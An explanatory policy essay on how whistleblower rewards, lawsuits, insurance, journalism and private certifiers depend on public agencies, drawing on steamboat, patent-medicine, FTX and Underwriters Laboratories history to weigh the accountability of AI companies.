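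### Why rewards decay

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, as the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report* explains. Payments fell steeply over two years while tips increased:

| Fiscal year | Awards | People rewarded | Whistleblower tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | about 18,000 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | about 25,000 |
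| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | about 27,000 |

The 2023 amount comes from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, and the recent figures for tips and awards come from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The award totals depend heavily on a few large awards. Two people shared about $98 million in 2024, but the remaining $157 million was still more than double the 2025 total. The number of tips is an even rougher measure, because two people sent more than half of the 2024 tips.

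Awards then more than doubled in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Even three times the 2025 amount would be well below the 2024 total, so the increase does not mean the programme has recovered. Awards also come long after tips, because the SEC has to investigate, win or settle, collect the money and then decide who deserves a share. Payment can be slow too. Of the $171 million the SEC paid out in fiscal 2025, $110.3 million was for awards from earlier years, according to Outten & Golden, another law firm.

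The recent fall in SEC cases will therefore reduce rewards mainly in later years. The SEC obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar, it could pay them at most $330 million, and the real figure will be much lower. Potential whistleblowers who follow the news can see that the SEC is bringing fewer cases, and may stay silent long before the awards shrink.

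Rewards under the False Claims Act are less exposed to this problem because insiders can sue even if the Justice Department declines to join. Whistleblowers filed a record number of these suits in fiscal 2025. However, the law would help an employee who knew that an AI seller had faked a test for an agency, but not one who knew that a consumer chatbot was dangerous.

Disclosure to the press does not depend on an agency winning a case. The engineer in the earlier example could still go to a newspaper after the SEC's caseload fell. If a story had a 50 per cent chance of getting the lie corrected, speaking would be worth $500,000 to the engineer even without a reward, against the same expected loss of $400,000.

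The law does little to protect insiders who take their concerns to the press. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to managers and officials, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure too when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. An AI employee who leaks a document therefore depends mostly on staying anonymous, which is difficult if only a dozen people have seen it.

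## Steamboats, patent medicines and crypto before regulation

Lawsuits, insurance, journalism and insiders' reports usually operate together, and a failure in one can weaken the others. Steamboats, patent medicines and cryptocurrency all grew quickly under few rules, with several of these checks in place. The public eventually learned of the danger each time, but that prevented less harm than one might expect.

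### Steamboats, 1816 to 1852

Steamboats carried people and goods cheaply up American rivers, but their boilers often exploded. The first major explosion was on the *Washington* in 1816. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions had killed about 3,270 people in the United States by 1848. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports a later count of 2,221 deaths over roughly the same period.

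Few people knew why steamboat boilers exploded. One popular theory was that the water inside broke down into hydrogen, which then ignited. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers experimented for several years and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the results outside its own journal, and few boatmen saw them. In 1849, the government published 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the results.

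Meanwhile, boatmen and mechanics were making boilers safer by trial and error. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In the years before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that kept working at the dock.

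Owners had a reason to buy such a pump because an explosion destroyed the boat. They had much less reason to care about passengers' lives, since victims rarely sued and many owners could not have paid them. In some states, relatives may have had no right to sue over a death. Suppose a safeguard cost $500 and cut the chance of an explosion by one percentage point. On a boat worth $30,000, it would save the owner an expected $300, so the owner would leave it out. If an explosion would kill 40 people, the safeguard would also save an average of 0.4 lives, but this would not save the owner any money.

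Other private checks did little to correct this. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions, much as many insurers now exclude AI. Bernhardt describes bored passengers urging captains to race, rather than avoiding reckless ones. Newspapers covered explosions in detail, and by 1850 at least one was calling members of Congress "criminally culpable" for failing to act. Several states had passed safety laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826, but most steamboat traffic crossed state lines, and the laws hardly affected it.

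Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law relied mainly on liability. If a boiler exploded, courts were to presume negligence unless the defendant proved otherwise, and officers whose carelessness killed someone could face manslaughter charges. The law also required inspections, but it set no standard for a sound boiler. According to *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008), inspectors competed for a $5 fee from the owner, and captains could choose the most lenient inspector along their route.

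The tougher penalties had little effect. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions, and six of the nine convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Juries did not want to convict a man of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 act had no measurable effect on explosions or deaths. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, thought the presumption of negligence had also driven some responsible owners out of the business.

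Burke nevertheless recommended relying on lawsuits and insurers. He wanted relatives to be able to sue over a death and shareholders to be liable for a steamboat company's damages, which would have addressed two of the main reasons suits failed. He also wanted the government to license engineers. His plan might have worked better than the 1838 act, but it depended partly on insurers who had already left the market.

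In 1852 Congress instead created a federal inspection service whose salaried inspectors could order repairs. They had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the permitted steam pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. At the owners' request, Congress dropped the presumption of negligence.

### How much the 1852 act achieved

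Deaths fell sharply on the western rivers, where most explosions happened:

| Western rivers | Five years before the act | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost, according to the Treasury | 1,571 | 315 |
| Deaths in boiler explosions, from Langlois and colleagues' data | 899 | 232 |
| Explosion deaths per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew | 106 | 19 |

The Treasury's comparison exaggerates the improvement. Mashaw points out that its earlier figure came from newspapers and its later one from the inspectors. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers had exaggerated by the same proportion before 1852, the true earlier number would have been about 790, and the fall about 60 per cent instead of 80.

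A more serious objection is that boats were becoming safer anyway. In Langlois and colleagues' data, explosions per mile travelled fell by about 80 per cent between the late 1820s and the five years before the act. But travel on the western rivers grew about 35-fold between 1825 and 1851, so deaths rose, and the public may not have noticed the improvement.

Langlois and colleagues therefore projected the earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened. Explosions per mile were 77 per cent below the projection in 1853, but only 42 per cent below it by 1860. This suggests that the act brought forward much of an improvement that would have come later. Even so, gaining a few years would have saved hundreds of lives. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on eight years of data after the act, and because the researchers also found a change, though a less clear one, when they ran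 the statistical test as if the act had passed in 1854 or 1856.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal inspection. That is possible, but they did not measure the effect of the research, and explosions were already becoming rarer before the Franklin Institute began its experiments.

The inspection service also made mistakes. It had hundreds of boats fitted with the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn of an overheated boiler. Bernhardt reports that the guard apparently worked badly and that engineers rebelled against it. Inspectors often settled for keeping pressures below about 170 pounds per square inch, which was above the legal limit. The deadliest steamboat explosion, on the *Sultana*, came in 1865.

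Public inspection seems to have revived one of the private checks, insurance. In its first annual report, the inspectors' board said insurers were much more willing to insure steamers that had passed inspection. Owners of boats the act did not cover later asked for inspections too. The board had an interest in reporting its own success, but its claim is plausible because insurers who could not judge a boiler themselves could rely on a certificate from someone who could.

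### Patent medicines before 1906

Patent medicines, few of which had patents, were branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, usually without saying what was in them. Many contained large amounts of alcohol, and some contained opium or cocaine. *The Great American Fraud* (Adams, 1905), a series in Collier's magazine, estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on them that year.

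The harm from patent medicines was much harder to see than an exploding boiler. Most sick people recover no matter what they take, and Adams observed that those who recovered wrote grateful testimonials, while those who died could not complain. Customers also had no easy way to learn that a tonic was mostly alcohol and water. Peruna, the best-selling brand, was about one part nearly pure alcohol to three parts water, with a tiny amount of drugs. It cost at most 18 cents a bottle to make and sold for a dollar.

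Newspapers could have warned their readers about patent medicines, but they depended on the makers' advertising. F. J. Cheney, who sold a catarrh remedy and led the makers' trade association, added a clause in red ink to his advertising contracts that cancelled them if the state passed a law hostile to his business, such as one requiring honest labels. Cheney told other makers that he had once reminded about forty papers of the clause, and that every one published an article against a bill the next week. Many other firms copied the idea.

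The makers could also get newspapers to stay silent. *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press* (Sullivan, 1905) describes a debate in the Massachusetts legislature on a bill to require labels listing the contents. About twenty members spoke over a whole afternoon, but Boston's newspapers, which normally covered the legislature closely, ignored the debate.

The exposure came mostly from magazines that could afford to lose this advertising. The *Ladies' Home Journal* had refused it since 1892 and campaigned against the makers before *Collier's* did. Magazines had to be careful, though. When the *Journal* wrongly said that a remedy sold by Dr. R. V. Pierce contained alcohol and opium, Pierce sued and won $16,000.

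Customers who sued the makers had more difficulty. They were already ill, so it was hard to prove that the medicine had caused further injury, and the makers could keep their formulas secret. Some customers won. In *Blood Balm Co. v. Cooper* (1889), Georgia's supreme court upheld damages for a man injured by a remedy he had taken as the label directed. But such cases were rare, and the damages were small compared with the makers' profits.

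Companies changed little in response to exposure alone. Peruna's maker told Adams that its formula had stayed essentially the same for several years. A Chicago pharmacy put up a sign calling patent medicines worthless, and its staff told customers the same, yet the medicines still made up a third of its business. The *Pittsburg Gazette* tried refusing the advertisements, got no support from readers and went back to printing them. These are anecdotes from a hostile reporter, but they suggest that many customers did not believe the warnings or did not care.

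Official action had somewhat more effect. In August 1905, the federal Office of Indian Affairs banned traders from selling Peruna on reservations because people were getting drunk on it. The tax authorities then ruled that medicines whose only active ingredient was alcohol were subject to liquor tax, and Peruna's maker added a laxative. The makers of Coca-Cola, which began as a tonic, had removed its cocaine by about 1903, soon after Georgia restricted the drug's sale. When North Dakota required labels to list dangerous ingredients from January 1906, the trade association resolved that its members would stop selling there, an option they would not have under a national law.

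Public agencies could fail to warn people too. Adams found that New York City's health department had analysed several catarrh powders more than two years earlier, found dangerous amounts of cocaine in them, and never published the results.

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in June 1906, less than nine months after Adams's series began, but efforts to pass such a law had started decades earlier. Legislators had introduced more than a hundred food and drug bills since 1879, and the Agriculture Department's chief chemist had campaigned for a law for years. Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking, *The Jungle*, also caused a public outcry a few months before the vote. The act required labels to disclose alcohol, opiates, cocaine and several other drugs, but it did not make companies prove that a medicine was safe. Congress added that requirement only in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic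 killed more than a hundred people.

### Crypto from 2017 to 2022

Several states licensed cryptocurrency exchanges, and federal agencies sued over fraud and unregistered token sales. But no American agency supervised a whole exchange as a bank regulator supervises a bank, and some of the largest exchanges operated offshore. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and later moved it to the Bahamas. By early 2022, investors valued it at $32 billion. It was secretly lending customers' deposits to his trading firm, Alameda Research.

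FTX had the kinds of private checks that might have caught this:

- **Investors.** Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, studied FTX for about eight months before investing $275 million. It relied partly on audited accounts. The outside investors took no seats on the main company's board.
- **Auditors.** Two accounting firms approved the 2021 accounts of FTX and its American affiliate. The SEC later accused one of them, Prager Metis, of failing to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda.
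- **Insurers.** Crypto insurance was scarce and mostly covered theft by outsiders. FTX displayed the balance of its own "insurance fund", but its co-founder Gary Wang testified that the number was invented.
- **Insiders.** At least seven people raised complaints, some of them about mixing customers' money with the company's.

The complaints never reached the public. FTX paid the seven whistleblowers a total of $25 million to settle, according to *FTX paid $25m to whistleblowers before bankruptcy*, DL News' summary of the bankruptcy court examiner's findings. One executive, who accused the group of misleading regulators and investors, received more than $16 million. An SEC reward would have taken years, but FTX could pay immediately, perhaps with its customers' money.

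Some evidence was public, but it was of limited use to anyone without a reason to suspect what it meant. Cryptocurrencies record transfers on public ledgers, and Nansen's *Blockchain Analysis* found that in June 2022 Alameda sent FTX about $4 billion worth of FTT, a token FTX had created. Nansen's analysts thought the tokens might have secured a loan, but they published this after the collapse, when they knew what to look for.

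The press exposed the problem on 2 November 2022, when CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* (2022) reported from a private document that Alameda had $14.6 billion in assets. About $5.8 billion of that, or 40 per cent, was in FTT, a token whose price depended on confidence in FTX. Four days later, the head of the rival exchange Binance said it would sell its FTT, worth about $584 million. On 8 November FTX stopped withdrawals and the token fell by 72 per cent, according to KPMG (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

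CoinDesk published its story even though, like the newspapers with Cheney's contracts, it had a financial reason to stay silent. Its owner, Digital Currency Group, also owned a crypto lender that did business with Alameda and went bankrupt within three months of the story.

Customers punished FTX within a week, far faster than any court could have, but many did not get their money out. White, in *Annotated*, cites a federal complaint alleging that in May or June Alameda had begun using customers' deposits to repay its lenders. The story probably stopped new customers from depositing money, but it could not recover the money already missing. Depositors who withdrew first were paid in full, which left less for everyone else.

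Public institutions did most of the punishing and compensating. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy court approved a plan that promised most customers about 118 per cent of what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed. The price of bitcoin had more than tripled by then, so customers who had held it were due far less than their coins would have been worth.

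Other exchanges responded by publishing "proof of reserves", which shows that an exchange controls certain coins at a particular moment. This is useful but easy to misread, because an accountant who looks only at the wallets would miss the exchange's debts. For example, an exchange might owe its customers $10 billion and hold $10 billion in its wallets, but if it borrowed $3 billion of those coins last week, it can't repay both its customers and the lender in full. In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars, which had produced such a report for Binance, stopped doing this work for crypto companies.

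### Finding harm and preventing it

| | Steamboats | Patent medicines | Crypto, mainly FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the harm | Everyone saw the explosions; researchers studied the causes | Doctors, state chemists and magazines | Insiders, then CoinDesk |
| Who could punish | Courts, but many owners were poor and juries lenient | Courts, though rarely; customers, if they believed the warnings | Customers, by withdrawing money; later, prosecutors |
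| What companies changed before new law | Better pumps, gauges and boiler iron | A few formulas, mostly after official action | Rival exchanges published their reserves |
| How long it took | 36 years from the first major explosion to effective inspection | 27 years from an early federal bill to the 1906 act | About five months from the repayments with customers' money to collapse |
| What ended the period | The 1852 act | The 1906 act | FTX's collapse, then an EU law in 2023 and a US law on stablecoins in 2025 |

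Exposure limits only future harm. If a fraudulent exchange takes in $100 million of deposits a month and steals all of it, a news story that exposes the fraud after ten months instead of twenty saves $1 billion, but the first $1 billion is gone. Preventing that loss too would require managers to expect to be caught and to fear the consequences. But Bankman-Fried could apparently buy insiders' silence, and the medicine makers had contracts that discouraged newspapers from writing about them.

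Steamboats are the clearest case of an industry becoming safer without effective regulation. The improvements came largely from better technology and from owners' interest in not losing their boats. AI developers have a similar interest in protecting their own systems, but a weaker one in protecting outsiders who cannot sue.

These three cases cannot show how often private checks fail. They are famous because they ended in a scandal or a law, and a boom in which companies fixed their products early would have produced neither. The harms also differ too much to compare directly, since steamboat passengers died while some crypto customers recovered 118 per cent of their old balances. The passage of a law at the end of a period also does not prove that the law was necessary, as the falling rate of boiler explosions shows.

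### Electrical goods and Underwriters Laboratories

Early electrical goods are a better case for private checks. Cheap wiring and fittings caused fires in the 1880s and 1890s, and fire insurers paid for much of the damage. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had come to Chicago for the World's Fair, used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers submitted products, and UL listed those that passed. From 1906 its inspectors also visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples.

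Joint funding solved the problem that an insurer paying for a test alone would get only a share of the savings. Suppose a badly designed switch will cause $2,000 of fire damage, spread evenly over 20 insurers, and testing it would cost $500. One insurer paying for the test would save only $100 in claims, but the 20 together would save $2,000. Manufacturers had a reason to cooperate because insurers and builders preferred listed products, and a maker of good switches could prove its products were better than a competitor's cheap ones.

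UL worked without a federal safety agency for electrical goods, but with help from city governments. Many cities adopted an electrical code that insurers had helped write, and their inspectors could refuse to approve a building with equipment that UL had not listed. Careless manufacturers therefore found UL much harder to ignore, and the effect of its label is difficult to separate from that of the inspectors.

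It is also hard to say how many fires UL prevented. Electricity spread so quickly that electrical fires could have increased even as each product became safer, and there is no record of fires per appliance comparable to the steamboat figures. The case for UL rests mostly on how it worked. It tested products before sale, rejected dangerous ones, and had funders who lost money when its tests were poor.

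Those conditions suited switches and wires better than they suit AI. A fire usually starts in an identifiable, insured building, and a switch that passes a test today will behave much the same next year. AI agents need testing far more often, as under the AIUC-1 standard, and their worst harms are mostly uninsured.

UL's record was also uneven. It had approved aluminium wiring for houses, and American builders installed it widely from the mid-1960s. The connections tended to loosen and overheat, and UL tightened its standards in the early 1970s, after fires had occurred. A later survey for the federal government found that homes with the older aluminium wiring were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have a connection reach dangerous conditions. In 1970 a national commission on product safety concluded that industry's voluntary standards were inadequate, and two years later Congress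 created a federal agency to set compulsory ones.

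## What private accountability needs from public agencies

City inspectors gave the Underwriters Laboratories label much of its force, and other private checks also rely on public bodies. Researchers disagree about what happens to these checks when agencies do less.

One hypothesis is substitution. An agency that stops bringing cases leaves violations unpunished and victims uncompensated, so private lawyers have more to sue over. The other hypothesis is dependence. Private checks use evidence that agencies collect, so they weaken when the agencies do. Clopton's *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* observes that research has typically treated agencies and private plaintiffs as substitutes. The two hypotheses predict different things:

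| After federal enforcement falls | Substitution | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits | Increase | Decrease, or stay level while violations increase |
| Their results | About as good as before | Judges dismiss more suits, and settlements shrink |
| Violations that nobody pursues | Few | Many, especially where the harm is hard to see |

### Shareholder suits and the SEC

Shareholders need an agency's help because the 1995 reform makes them present facts about managers' intent before they can obtain the company's documents. *Newfound appreciation for private securities-fraud rights of action to protect the public* (Henssler and Folkerth, 2025) describes two suits in which the timing of that help mattered.

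Investors accused the sportswear company Under Armour of hiding a slowdown in its growth. A judge dismissed their case twice for lack of evidence of intent. While they were appealing, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company was under federal investigation, and the investors used the news to revive their suit. The SEC fined Under Armour $9 million, and the investors settled for $434 million. In a suit against the car rental company Hertz, the SEC's findings came too late to help investors. They contradicted the company's innocent explanation, but the SEC published them more than a year after a judge had dismissed the suit for good.

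Henssler and Folkerth represent shareholders and want easier pleading rules. Their Under Armour example supports both hypotheses. The private suit recovered 48 times as much as the SEC did, but it reached discovery only after news of a federal investigation.

Larger samples show the same pattern, with exceptions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The SEC and "Piggyback" Securities Litigation* (2020) reports that class actions are more likely to survive a motion to dismiss, and settle for more, when the SEC brings a parallel case. This may be because the SEC chooses the strongest cases. In 2023, however, the median settlement was lower with a parallel SEC case than without one, for the third time in ten years, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements*. Only 12 per cent of the suits that settled that year had a parallel SEC case.

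Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020), in *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, come closer to isolating the value of the agency's information. SEC staff write to companies with questions about their filings. The SEC has published these letters since 2005, but before then outsiders could read them only by requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act. In a sample of 382 suits against companies that had received such letters, the researchers compared suits filed before the relevant letters were published with suits filed afterwards. Judges dismissed fewer of the later suits, and those that settled did so for more money. The SEC's choice of targets cannot easily explain the difference, because it had written to every company in the comparison. But lawyers who waited for the letters may also have been more careful in other ways.

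The researchers also found that private suits and SEC letters targeted the same companies more often after the letters were published. There was no such change for SEC investigations, which stayed secret. Publication also seems to have improved the SEC's work. Its staff had been less likely to write to companies that made large political contributions, and that pattern reversed once the letters were public.

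Other evidence suggests that private enforcement can substitute for public enforcement. In *SEC Investigations and Securities Class Actions* (2016), Choi and Pritchard compared class actions without an SEC investigation to SEC investigations without a class action. They concluded that private lawyers identified violations at least as precisely as the SEC.

The retreat since 2025 is a more direct test, though a short one so far. Shareholders filed 207 class actions in 2025, down from 226 in 2024, and most of the fall came in the second half of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. If private suits were replacing SEC enforcement, filings should have risen. But the number of suits also depends on how often share prices drop, and lawyers had little time to react to the change at the SEC. Although there were fewer suits, the companies'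 combined fall in market value when the alleged truth came out rose from $429 billion to a record $694 billion. Private lawyers may therefore replace the SEC mainly where there is the most money to recover.

The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* summarises a working paper by Khurana, Kyung and Li on whether private lawsuits increase when a public agency gains investigative power. Shareholders filed more class actions when the SEC gained better access to companies' audit records and witnesses, as would be expected if private lawsuits depend on public agencies.

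Agency enforcement may substitute for private suits better than the reverse, because an agency can demand documents before it sues. *The Impact of Private Litigation on the Strategy of SEC Public Enforcement* (Swanson) examines two Supreme Court rulings that restricted shareholder suits. The SEC responded by pursuing more of the affected companies, but this made up for only part of the lost private enforcement.

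### Citizen suits against polluters

Most federal environmental laws let private citizens sue. When federal environmental enforcement collapsed in the early 1980s, environmental groups responded with a campaign of lawsuits under the Clean Water Act. This is probably the best American example of private enforcement replacing public enforcement, but it relied on public data. The act requires factories to measure what they discharge and report the results to the government, and anyone can read the reports. A group could often prove a violation by comparing a factory's own report with its permit.

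Citizens sue polluters less often where the law makes it harder. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) examined 16 years of environmental citizen suits and found that only 18 per cent were against private entities, while most challenged government policy. Barriers to suing were lowest under laws such as the Clean Water Act. Suits also need an organisation to bring them. Gardner's *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (2025) used the notices that citizens must send before suing polluters and found that the presence of interest groups influenced where suits occurred.

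*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that citizen suits led agencies to monitor polluters more but punish them less. It used differences between courts to isolate cause and effect. This suggests that private suits can take over some punishment from an agency but are a poor replacement for its monitoring.

### Which federal cases the states took over

State attorneys general have picked up several cases that federal agencies dropped in 2025. New York sued the bank Capital One over its savings accounts, and the operator of the payment network Zelle over fraud, after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned its cases against both. Oregon sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase two months after the SEC dropped its case.

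All three are well known, and in each case the state could start from a published federal complaint. Claypool counted 159 cancelled or frozen federal actions, and a full answer would require checking whether a state took over each one. The examples so far fit the view that states replace the most visible cases first. They also show states relying on earlier federal work, so if agencies open fewer investigations, states will inherit fewer complaints.

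Some federal work has no obvious state replacement. Claypool's list includes an order against Bank of America, which had allegedly failed to collect required demographic data on mortgage applicants. The bureau ended the order three years early. Without complete records, a state or a reporter would struggle to show that the bank's lending software was biased.

States can also retreat when the federal government does. The Center for Progressive Reform's *N.Y. Times Article on Water Pollution a Timely Reminder* says that both state and federal enforcement lapsed in the early Reagan years. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but its account is a reason not to assume that states will always compensate. Today's states have been more active, at least against OpenAI and Meta.

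### The public inputs

Every private check needs courts. They enforce insurance policies and purchasing contracts, protect reporters from baseless libel claims and can order a company to rehire a whistleblower. The checks also take other things from public bodies, some of which private sources can partly replace:

| Check | Public input besides courts | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tort suits | Incident reports and findings from safety investigations | Discovery, once a judge lets the case proceed |
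| Shareholder suits | SEC letters, investigations and findings | Journalists, short sellers and former employees |
| Insurance | Incident data from the whole industry | The insurer's own claims |
| Purchasing conditions | Government auditors and prosecutors | Private certifiers and suits by whistleblowers |
| Journalism | Inspection reports and staff who release them | Leaks and court documents |
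| Insider reporting | An agency that can act on a tip and sometimes pay for it | A newspaper |
| State enforcement | Federal complaints and data | The state's own investigators |

Agency findings are especially valuable to plaintiffs because federal courts generally admit factual findings from official investigations as evidence in civil cases, unless there is reason to distrust them. A family that sues can therefore use the results of an investigation that would have cost it millions of dollars to repeat.

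### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are among the few AI products with a compulsory public record of accidents, although the federal reports now arrive more slowly and cover somewhat less. Each report describes where and when the crash happened, which vehicle and system were involved, and how badly anyone was hurt. The road safety agency publishes most of this, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential.

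Lawyers use earlier crashes to show that a company knew about a danger, which helps prove negligence and can justify punitive damages. The earlier crashes must be similar enough to the one in the lawsuit, so a long public list is much more useful than a few news stories. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. No single family could have assembled that record. Someone who sues over a chatbot has no equivalent list of earlier injuries.

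Insurers need the data to set prices. Suppose robotaxis across the industry have 30 injury crashes in 10 million miles, and each costs $100,000. The expected cost is 30 cents a mile, but the crash count could be low by chance, so a cautious insurer might allow for a true cost of up to 43 cents. If the insurer can see only its own customers, who had 10 crashes in a third of the miles, its best estimate is still 30 cents, but the cautious figure rises to about 55 cents. It will probably charge more for the uncertainty or exclude the risk.

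Insurers can sometimes get data from companies instead of public agencies. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Such a comparison needs the company's cooperation, and a company with a poor record has less reason to give it. The federal reports, for their part, don't include the miles driven, which an insurer needs to calculate a rate.

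A legal duty to report also discourages companies from omitting details. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to the agency omitted the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. A voluntary database would have no comparable penalty for an incomplete report.

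### A chain with one weak link

A company pays for harm only if someone detects the harm, proves that the company caused it and collects the money:

expected sanction = harm × chance of detection × chance of proving cause × chance of collecting payment

Suppose an AI system that orders medicines for hospitals has a fault that will cause $200 million of harm. The chance of detection is 0.5 and the other two chances are 0.4 and 0.5, so the expected sanction is $20 million. A $15 million precaution would prevent the harm, and the company takes it because it costs less than the expected sanction. If hospitals then stop reporting such incidents and the chance of detection halves to 0.25, the expected sanction drops to $10 million. The company would now save money by skipping the precaution, even though it would still prevent $200 million of harm.

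The damage may also make cause harder to prove, because lawyers often use incident reports for that as well. If the chance of proving cause also halved, to 0.2, the expected sanction would be only $5 million.

Doubling the damages to $400 million would restore the expected sanction to $20 million only if the company could pay. If it has only $250 million, taking everything it owns would produce an expected sanction of $12.5 million, still less than the cost of the precaution. A larger award also gives the company more reason to appeal, move its assets or hide evidence. If doubling the award halved the chance of collecting it, the expected sanction would stay at $10 million.

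Judges would also need to know how far detection had fallen, which is hard to estimate because undetected cases leave little trace. If nobody detects a harm, multiplying the damages will not deter it. Larger awards also do not compensate victims whose injuries remain unknown.

Legislators could instead make the company prove that its system was not the cause. If this raised the second chance from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected sanction would return to $20 million. This works only if the company can pay, which many steamboat owners could not have done under the 1838 law.

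### Old evidence and new cases

Private checks can appear to work for years after public agencies stop providing what they depend on. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* for 2025, the median case settled that year took 3.5 years from filing to the settlement hearing. The median settlement was $17.3 million, the highest since 1997. These results came mostly from suits filed by 2022, so they are weak evidence of how easily an investor could discover a fraud in 2025. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some tort claims take decades to reach a final judgment.

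Counts of pending suits and settlements can mislead because they respond slowly to a drop in new filings. Suppose people file 100 suits a year and each lasts exactly three and a half years, so 350 are pending at any time. If an agency then stops publishing incident reports and new filings halve, 300 suits will still be pending a year later, a fall of only 14 per cent, and the number of settlements will not have changed. Settlements will halve two and a half years after that.

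Several of the largest results of 2026 relied on evidence that was years old. The states' settlement with Meta came almost five years after Frances Haugen's disclosures, so it is better evidence of how well insiders and reporters could detect harm in 2021 than of how well they can now. Decay would show up sooner in the number of new incident reports and suits, and in the time agencies take to answer records requests.

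Recovery also takes time. A new administration can restart enforcement fairly quickly, but it cannot retrieve reports that nobody wrote. Companies delete logs, witnesses forget, and legal deadlines pass. Investors, for example, must generally sue for securities fraud within five years of the violation. If companies went unmonitored from 2026 to 2028, the missing evidence could weaken lawsuits into the 2030s, even if the government resumed collecting data in 2029.
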